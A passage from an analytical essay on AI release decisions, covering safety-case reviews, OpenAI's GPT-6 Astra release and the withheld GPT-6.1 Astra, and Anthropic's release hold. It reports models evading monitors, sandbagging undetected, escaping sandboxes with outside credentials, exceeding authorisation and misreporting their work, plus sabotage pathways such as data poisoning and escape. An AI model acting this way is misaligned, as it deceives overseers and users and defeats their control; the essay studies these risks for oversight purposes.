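An engineer who plans to give the agent 500 tasks a day can now expect about one stray change daily, and can decide whether the team's backups are good enough. A critic can also use these figures to challenge the result. The limit corresponds to a rate of 0.25 percent, but the interval extends to 0.5 percent, so the agent passed even though its true rate may be twice what the company meant to allow. The company could reply that it set the limit on the count, not on the rate.

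Companies rarely write this way about their largest risks. In September 2026, Cotra observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A better template won't be enough because, as she also noted, researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Counting stray file changes comes close to measuring the harm itself, but a precise rate on a benchmark may be a poor guide to the danger of loss of control. The record should state what links the two, if the developer knows.

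### What companies publish about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index offers the widest view of current practice. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 prominent general-purpose products and recorded 45 fields for each, using information that was public by 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers each covered certain subjects across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes. Twenty-three percent responded, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments.

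Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44 percent) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60 percent) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66 percent) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56 percent) |

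The gap is specific to safety. Of the 227 empty fields in the Index, 135 concern safety. Among the other 1,110 fields, 92 are empty, or about 8 percent. Companies that describe their prices, features and technical connections in detail disclose much less about testing. The Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had capability benchmark results, often without comparable safety disclosures.

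Coverage also varies widely between companies. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's products each had information in one.

Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number depends somewhat on the definition. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two products with a dedicated agent-specific system card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

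These findings do not show that the other companies failed to test their agents. The researchers used only public sources, and they distinguish "None found", meaning no public information, from "None", meaning confirmed absence. A company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because its business customers receive the results under contract. The Index also leaves out documents about the underlying model, which is reasonable given how much the harness can change a model's behaviour. As a result, an agent can have empty safety fields even if its underlying model is well tested and documented.

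Other limits affect the numbers less predictably. The Index draws on sources in English and Mandarin, and may have missed documents in other languages. It excludes agents for a single profession and agents that companies use only internally. Since few developers sent corrections, some errors may remain. A filled field does not guarantee quality, because the Index records whether information exists and the average entry is 14 words long. For example, a customer can learn almost nothing from the public information about HubSpot's penetration test.

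Buyers can't tell an untested agent from one with unpublished test results unless they ask the company, and the public can't ask. A decision that relies on unpublished tests therefore fails the second condition for a checkable decision, even if the tests were excellent.

### How a safety case links claim and evidence

A safety case must explain which results justify release, whereas a system card can list dozens of results without doing so. The safety case begins with a claim about a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Its argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims, if true, would together establish the main one.

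Suppose the invoice agent handles 3,000 invoices a month, and the company claims that honest mistakes will cost it less than €15,000 a month on average. Its evidence is that the agent made no errors on 3,000 test invoices and that a bank record shows payments above €5,000 fail. The company argues that the test result gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, so it can expect fewer than three wrong payments a month. Since each payment is capped at €5,000, the average loss would be below €15,000.

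Laying the argument out this way shows what it depends on. If the company raises the cap to €50,000, the same test supports only a limit of €150,000, even though the agent has not changed. The argument includes the word "honest" because the test contained no forged invoices, so the company needs a separate argument about fraud.

Anthropic published a much larger argument of this kind on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, by which they meant misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report, but it has the parts of a safety case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets them out:

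- The main claim is that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contribute very little to the risk of catastrophe through sabotage.
- The argument divides sabotage into nine pathways, such as hiding a weakness in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or escaping and operating independently. If each pathway contributes little, so does sabotage as a whole.
- Three general claims count against every pathway. Opus 4 is unreliable on highly complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one conversation to the next.
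- The evidence includes capability tests, an alignment audit, the behaviour of models already in use and information about safeguards.

Because the argument was divided into claims, METR could assess each one separately. It asked whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether it agreed with the claim. It accepted the division into nine pathways and the conclusion on each. It agreed fully with the first general claim but only mostly with the other two.

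The main dispute was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not plan something complex without leaving signs in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without stating it in its reasoning. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, but warned that Anthropic might be overconfident about how well monitoring worked and how rarely the model would misbehave.

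If the model can hide its reasoning, tests of its goals may be misleading too, so the three general claims support each other less than they appear to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that any one of them, if true, would be enough to keep the risk low. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. If an error in the second claim always makes the third wrong too, that chance rises to one in 100. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. With a more capable model, the first claim would be weaker and the dispute over hidden reasoning would matter more.

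METR also criticised the report for not making clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Safety case writers can test for this by removing each piece of evidence in turn and asking whether they would still approve the use. Evidence whose removal would not change their decision belongs in an appendix.

### The February 2026 report under review

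A later report from Anthropic fared worse. Its February 2026 risk report included a section on automated research, the danger that AI could take over research and development and speed it up beyond human control. METR published two versions of its review in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* summarises Anthropic's argument in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not able, or very close to being able, to automate fully the work needed for research in key fields. Anthropic used AI research as its test case because it understands that field best.
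2. This is enough to consider the risk low for the time being.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or from a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field is therefore very low.

METR agreed with the first and third steps but marked itself "uncertain" on the second, which connects them. Overall, METR believed the conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

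Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to distinguish between its models, so the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent.

METR rated this lack of detail a significant issue. The survey result would have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance of crossing a dangerous threshold at zero or at 40 percent, which is too high to call "very unlikely".

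Another problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 participants who initially chose something other than "Unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even if the conversations were fair, some of the other 11 may also have misread the question. Because nobody asked them, the follow-up could only move answers toward "Unlikely".

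The summary also contained a factual error. One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so only 15 people had given the answer that Anthropic attributed to all 16. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

METR also objected to the survey's wording. Employees could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on programmers' productivity, because of its own randomised trials of that effect.

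The most important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without it. If models did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while humans only chose the direction, progress might still accelerate enough to be dangerous. METR's November study partly supported this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study put Anthropic's progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, with little fully autonomous work. A finding that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not have predicted this speedup.

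Anthropic told METR in correspondence that the missing respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to make clear in the report that this person had never answered directly, so it removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The four remaining significant issues concerned the survey's coarse answer options, its reliability, the gap between full automation and acceleration, and the untested assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

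METR based its agreement that the risk was very low on evidence from after February, namely its own test results and the lack of any credible report, over months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important scientific field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. The later evidence vindicated Anthropic's conclusion but was not available to someone reading the report in February. When Anthropic relied on the survey, the report gave readers too little information to tell whether its judgement was sound or correct by luck.

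### How the other reviews compare

Part of the contrast with the favourable 2025 review comes from timing. For the pilot, METR commented on drafts while Anthropic was still writing. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR therefore graded a report that its own criticism had improved. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March, after Anthropic had finished the report, so the public could see the mistakes as well as the criticism.

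The pilot also combined several lines of evidence, so a weakness in one did not decide the outcome, whereas the February section relied heavily on one survey. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed another Anthropic document from the same period, also about Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. This suggests that METR's standards had not simply become stricter.

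In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the report's section on this risk for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test whether the conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the description is accurate. In the 2025 pilot, METR could also question key employees and examine sample data. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

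METR had much deeper access for its November review of the August section on automated research. It again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had recommended tracking measures such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research. By November it had seen Anthropic's data on both, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models.

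The dispute was now about how Anthropic had summarised its estimate of the speed-up from AI. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as considerable but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

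Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but it was an inadequate record because the threshold was a doubling and readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. One more line could have given the estimate and a range.

### Long documents and withheld detail

One objection to better documentation is that it mostly produces longer documents. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and few customers will read that much before buying a subscription. Readers can miss a decisive weakness in the middle of such a report, and a company can cite the page count as proof that it was careful.

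Cutting the detail would have made the February report harder to criticise. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but it also disclosed that five employees had first given a different answer. In a two-page card, the company might have kept only the first statement, which was inaccurate. Length is mainly a problem when a document does not direct readers to what matters.

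A developer can solve most of this with an opening page that lists the main claims, the critical evidence for each, the weakest point and the change that would require a new assessment. In the case of the February section, readers would have learned from that page that the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Customers could stop there, and specialists could go on to the survey questions. The page can itself be selective, so it should cite the exact passage that supports each claim.

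The objection that detail helps rivals or attackers is harder to answer because it is sometimes true. The text of a working prompt injection helps an attacker, and a description of a new training method helps a competitor. An attack's success rate is less sensitive than the attack itself. OpenAI could publish the 8.5 percent attack success rate for Astra without publishing the prompts Gray Swan used.

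METR's review of the 2025 pilot shows how redaction can work. Anthropic asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR found them justified on balance. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise what it had hidden about the differences between models. The final version described the kind of evidence METR had seen but omitted the figures, so readers still had to trust METR on those.

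In November 2026, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages on the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded publicly to the study, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up might show others how to replicate it and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

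That is a good reason to withhold the causes, since a competitor could copy a method, but a much weaker reason to withhold the size of the effect, which tells competitors little about how to achieve it. The published version of METR's study estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic could let METR publish that in November, a similar estimate in August would probably not have revealed any secrets.

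## Deciding to release, restrict, delay or withhold

Even when the record is good, someone still has to compare it with the criteria and decide what to do. A developer can release the system as planned, restrict it to fewer users or functions, delay it until it meets a stated condition, or withhold that version altogether.

### From test results to an outcome

The decision takes five steps:

1. Compare each result with the criterion written before the test. A good average does not cancel a failure on one criterion.
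2. Judge whether the safeguards hold, as a whole and in the set-up that users will get.
3. State the residual risk: what can still go wrong, how often and how badly.
4. Choose one of the four outcomes.
5. Record who decided, on whose advice, and what evidence would change the decision.

The second step is easy to get wrong because developers stack safeguards but usually test them one at a time. If a model fails to refuse a share *a* of harmful requests, and a classifier misses a share *b* of the requests that the model failed to refuse, then a share *ab* gets through. Testing the classifier separately can underestimate *b*, because an attacker who rewords a request until the model accepts it may well have reworded it into something the classifier misses too. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10 percent of harmful requests, and the classifier misses 4 percent of all harmful requests but 30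 percent of those the model fails to refuse. Multiplying the two separately measured rates gives 0.4 percent, but the true figure is 3 percent.

In the fourth step, it helps to ask where the fault is. If the danger comes from one function that the developer can switch off, restriction may be enough. If a safeguard is too weak and engineers know how to strengthen it, a delay makes sense, provided that someone records how strong it must become. A fault in the model's behavior that can appear in any task is worse, because neither removing a function nor delaying the release will fix it.

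Any of these decisions could apply to the agent that pays suppliers' invoices. If it fails only on handwritten invoices, the company can release it for printed invoices only. If the fraud check misses forgeries, the company can delay release until the check passes its own test. If the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier and then reports success, the company should withhold that version, because the clerks who supervise it rely on its reports.

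### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is one of the best-documented recent decisions. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company reached its first conclusion, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, and published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws that nobody has yet reported or fixed) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

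On 7 August, OpenAI published no scores but listed new safeguards, including isolated test environments, tighter network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. It also put monitors on every agentic use of Astra, whether in training, testing or ordinary work. These monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts it. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. It took these steps because Astra might have crossed the threshold, before it had established that the model had done so. Waiting for the formal finding would have left Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

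*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that finding on 1 September, this time with evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack on a hardened browser in which just opening a web file ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

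By then, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it assessed as higher risk. For the launch, it was also adding monitors that could stop the model's own unauthorised actions. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a paused action, while a task sent through the API would stop. The company concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to achieve this.

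The capability finding is the stronger half of that post. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described one browser, one operating system and a benchmark built on a single engine. OpenAI could have argued that this was not yet "many", and Irregular's report that Astra could not break fully hardened targets would have supported that argument. Instead, OpenAI took the cautious reading and accepted the resulting duties.

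Its judgement on the safeguards is harder to assess. The refusal rate corresponds to *a* in the formula above, at 8.5 percent, but the post gives no figure for *b*. OpenAI also announced that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still running a new wave of attacks on them. Two days later it reported that it had run new rounds to validate the improvements. Outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result in those two days would have stopped the launch.

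OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with a system card and a short safety summary. In the summary, OpenAI said that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and that it monitors all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI left the most advanced cybersecurity functions out of the public version. A small group of testers got those first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow.

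The summary also contains the plainest statement of residual risk in the sequence. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI responded that testers had told the model to do this, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the monitors are there in case the model's alignment fails, and a model with the goal of avoiding them is the one most likely to try what the testers asked for.

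### A decision record for Astra

The table is a one-page decision record filled in from the three posts. "Blank" means that OpenAI did not supply the entry in any of them, though it may well have the answer in its internal reports.

| Entry | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- |
| System | GPT-6 Astra. Exact version tested: blank |
| Users and functions | Broad release, with advanced cybersecurity work limited to a small group of testers at first |
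| Capability criterion | The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, published before the tests |
| Evidence on capability | Exploit benchmarks, and working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Criterion for safeguards | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Pass mark: blank |
| Evidence on safeguards | 91.5 percent refusal on cyber jailbreaks. Share of attacks that get past every layer: blank |
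| Residual risk | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when pushed to. Likely frequency and size of harm: blank |
| Outcome | Restrict |
| Options rejected, and why | Blank |
| Who decided | "We". Names, the Safety Advisory Group's advice and any dissent: blank |
| Dates | Critical level not ruled out: 6 August. Decision to release: blank |
| What would change the decision | Blank |
| Who can withdraw the model | Blank |

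OpenAI's posts give the most detail on what the model can do and the least on how the company decided to release it. They omit the threshold the model had to meet and the conditions under which the company would reverse its decision. These omissions matter more than the exact date of the decision, which few readers need, or the name of anyone who argued against a launch, which a company has reasons to withhold.

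OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions by recalibrating the safeguards to interrupt less legitimate work and by widening access through Daybreak, but it named no finding that would lead it to tighten them. This omission became a practical problem on 28 September, when AISI published its full study of Astra's unrequested attacks in simulation. The study reported a higher rate than the partial AISI results in the system card at launch, and readers could not tell whether it was bad enough to reopen the decision.

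A single sentence could have filled the gap, such as "Astra loses internet access in Codex after one confirmed attack on an outside system that our monitors failed to stop, and the head of security can order this alone." The company might regret so strict a rule and could choose a milder one, but customers would know which news to watch for in either case.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

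On the day AISI published its study, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also named a fault in how the model communicates to the user about the work it has done.

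Exceeding scope is worse when the agent also misreports what it did, because the user may not know there is damage to repair. At PocketOS, a 48-hour window for undoing deletions would be little help to a user who believed the agent had only fixed a login. Unreliable reports also weaken human approval, because the person approving the next step relies on the agent's account of the last one.

Jain attributed the failure to a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its scope, but also to avoid "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont likewise writes that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

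In an invented example of this trade-off, an agent receives 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them run into an obstacle such as an expired password. A less persistent version of the agent gives up on 60 of these and bypasses an access control once. A more persistent version gives up on only 20 but bypasses an access control four times. Customers will notice within a week that the completion rate has risen from 94 to 98 percent, but they may never notice that the rate of out-of-scope actions has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 percent if the agent leaves those actions out of its reports. Training that rewards finished tasks therefore favours the more persistent version unless it also penalises bypassing access controls.

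The trade-off does not always hold, though. In the hacking exercises where GPT-6 Astra left the forbidden targets alone, it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Anthropic had a similar result when it ran Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Over the same versions, the models got better at finding software flaws.

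Both developers have improved restraint and ability together from one model to the next. Part of Anthropic's improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it suspected a test, since Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models did. A later model can also lose these gains. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and within four weeks the company had a successor that it could not trust to stay in scope.

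Published criteria covered these faults only in part. OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical threshold for exceeding authorisation or for misreporting work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI did require a "very high standard for alignment" from models with critical cyber abilities, along with safeguards against unauthorised actions that could cause serious harm. Those requirements would cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers, but not one that edits a colleague's spreadsheet without permission or reports a test as passed without running it. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" but did not define it, and the statement included no test results.

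OpenAI already had the data to set a numerical limit for release. In its replay of 54,218 employee coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags for serious misaligned actions. The company could have announced that any successor must do no worse on the same tasks, and set a similar limit for false reports. It would have had to decide beforehand how to treat a close result. If GPT-6.1 Astra had drawn 50 flags, for example, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally good models roughly one time in ten. That result would fail a rule that requires evidence that the new model is at least as good, but pass a rule that blocks release only on proof that it is worse.

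Even the outcome is unclear. In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while the Associated Press reported a delay. Customers could not tell from either description what the model would have to do before OpenAI released it. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had moved on to another version.

A company should give its reasons for withholding a model, even when it errs on the side of caution. The public loses little if OpenAI shelves a model that was in fact safe, but staff may go on using a withheld model, and the statement did not address that. The reasons would also show what standard the next model has to meet. Without them, OpenAI could release a successor with the same fault rate, and nobody outside the company would know that the standard had changed.

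### What Anthropic's hold covers

Anthropic announced on 30 November, in a passage of Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes, that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

Three weeks earlier, on 9 November, Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are versions of the same underlying model. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and has safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations.

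Amodei named no model and gave no starting date, so outsiders have to infer the scope. Coverage at the time did not always clarify it. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, fits the delayed training run better, since Anthropic had not yet begun to train that model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* is more careful and refers to the general release of "some" frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had meanwhile continued to update Mythos and Fable.

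The hold most likely covers models that are more capable than the 5.2 pair and that Anthropic has trained or nearly finished but not launched. Amodei tied the missing standard to "more capable models", and Fable 5.2 was already on sale. The hold may instead have begun before 9 November and delayed the 5.2 launch, among others, but then Anthropic would have resumed general release before the essay described the pause as still under way. Because Anthropic's promise concerns "general release", it could still give a model under the hold to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos, without breaking that promise.

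Whichever reading is right, existing customers lost nothing because of the hold. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) makes the same point about the training delay, which leaves the current models on sale.

The stated reason is plausible, since Anthropic had already admitted in August that its classifiers had a gap it had missed for eleven months. But it seems to conflict with the company's claim at the November launch that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's while blocking about 55 percent fewer requests. Both statements can be true if a stronger model needs stronger classifiers. However, a drop in blocks can mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Readers need the rate at which the same set of attacks gets past each version to tell which happened. They also need the rate Anthropic would accept for the next version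 to judge the hold.

### Can anyone verify a delay?

The newsletter Tech Trenches was sceptical of Anthropic's announcements for two reasons. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, so nobody outside can confirm that anything was delayed. The pause also lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". The newsletter aimed this criticism mainly at the delayed training run, but it applies more strongly to the hold on general release, because Anthropic named neither the models nor the launch dates it had pushed back.

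Both complaints have precedents. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Tech Trenches adds that he disclosed in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it had probably lost a good part of its lead as a result. Both accounts may be accurate, but the public heard them afterwards, from the company that benefits from them.

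Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before it had a model at the third level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections with no such warning signs in its policy. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. A marked-up document on Anthropic's site recorded the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention that the promise had been removed.

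Anthropic's defenders can point to the share prospectus, which supports the claim that the company postponed training but does not cover the hold on releases. Outside reviewers from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company and could confirm both the dates and the classifier results, if their access extends that far. thezvi doubts that it does, but still credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests. Defenders can also argue that a false claim of delay would hurt nobody directly, because it would give the company unearned credit without making the model more dangerous.

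That last answer addresses the missing start date but not when the delay should end. If Anthropic lifts the hold while its classifiers are still too weak, the public bears the risk. Even a verified delay may achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. It is therefore more useful to ask what standard must be met before the delay ends.

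A developer could meet both complaints without revealing its plans to competitors. It would write the model's name, the planned launch date and the required classifier score in a file, along with a long random string so that nobody could guess the contents by trial and error. It would then publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the model launches, the developer would publish the file, and anyone could recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged, then compare the plan with what happened.

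The method proves that a plan existed on a certain day, but not that anyone meant to follow it. A company could also register five plans and later reveal only the one that makes it look most cautious. To rule that out, it would have to number the fingerprints and eventually reveal the plan behind each one. The scores would still come from the company's own tests unless an outsider repeated them. Even so, the company couldn't lower its standard halfway through a delay without leaving evidence.

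### Commercial pressure in both directions

Companies are under obvious pressure to release. Amodei wrote of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and the companies compete on price as well as ability. Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens with version 5.2, and Goel reports that this made it cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also gained investors who expect growth when it went public on 19 November. Scripps News put the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

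Caution can also benefit the developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei's essay appeared. The company was under heavy criticism at the time. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. A public delay answers such critics and helps with recruitment. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic.

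The share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The newsletter Tech Trenches, though hostile to the essay, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy it. The newsletter also says that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing near product launches and fundraising, but admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. There were so many launches in 2026 that almost any warning would have come near one.

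OpenAI's incentives were just as mixed when it decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome, and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about the safety of their products. It also had an ordinary business reason to hold the model back, since few companies will pay for an agent that oversteps its permissions and reports poorly on what it has done.

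Outsiders therefore cannot infer much from a company's motives about whether its decision was right. A company can be right to delay a model even if it does so for publicity, and it can release one for the money after every test has come out well. A developer can, however, change who signs the decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision, so the people who answer to investors for revenue also judge the risk. The company with the invoice agent gave the decision to a head of financial control who did not report to the product team. A frontier developer could require a similar signature from someone whose pay does not depend on the launch, and publish that person's reasons whenever they disagree with the executives.

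## Widening access in stages and pulling it back

An executive who approves an agent's release can widen access in stages. The company can start with a few users, disable some of the model's abilities or make the agent ask before it acts, and relax these limits as evidence comes in. It can also tighten them again if it has kept the means to do so.

### What a stage can limit

The oldest way to stage a release is to limit who has access. A company might start with its own engineers, add 1,000 volunteers and then admit every customer. This caps the number of users a fault can affect. It protects outsiders less, because a single user's agent can break into a system owned by someone who doesn't use the product.

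A stage can also limit which capabilities users can access, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group. This works when the danger is confined to one field and the safeguards can detect requests in that field.

The most important limit for agents is on what they can do without approval. For example, an agent may prepare a payment but have to wait for a clerk to send it.

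A tight limit of one kind can justify a looser limit of another kind. An AI travel agent might be safe enough to release to 100,000 users if it can spend at most €50, but to only ten if it has an unlimited company card. A developer should still loosen one limit at a time. If complaints rise after the developer doubles the number of users and removes the approval step in the same week, it will not know which change to reverse.

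### Limits that a customer sets

An agent's developer sets only the outer limits on what it can do. The business that buys the agent has to set narrower limits, because it knows which of its databases matter and which payments it can recover. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a form for this called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent in two departments writes two.

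The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also has a register of "consequential events", actions with serious legal, financial, security or similar effects, which records whether anyone can reverse each action and who must approve it. For the agent that pays suppliers' invoices, the entries might be:

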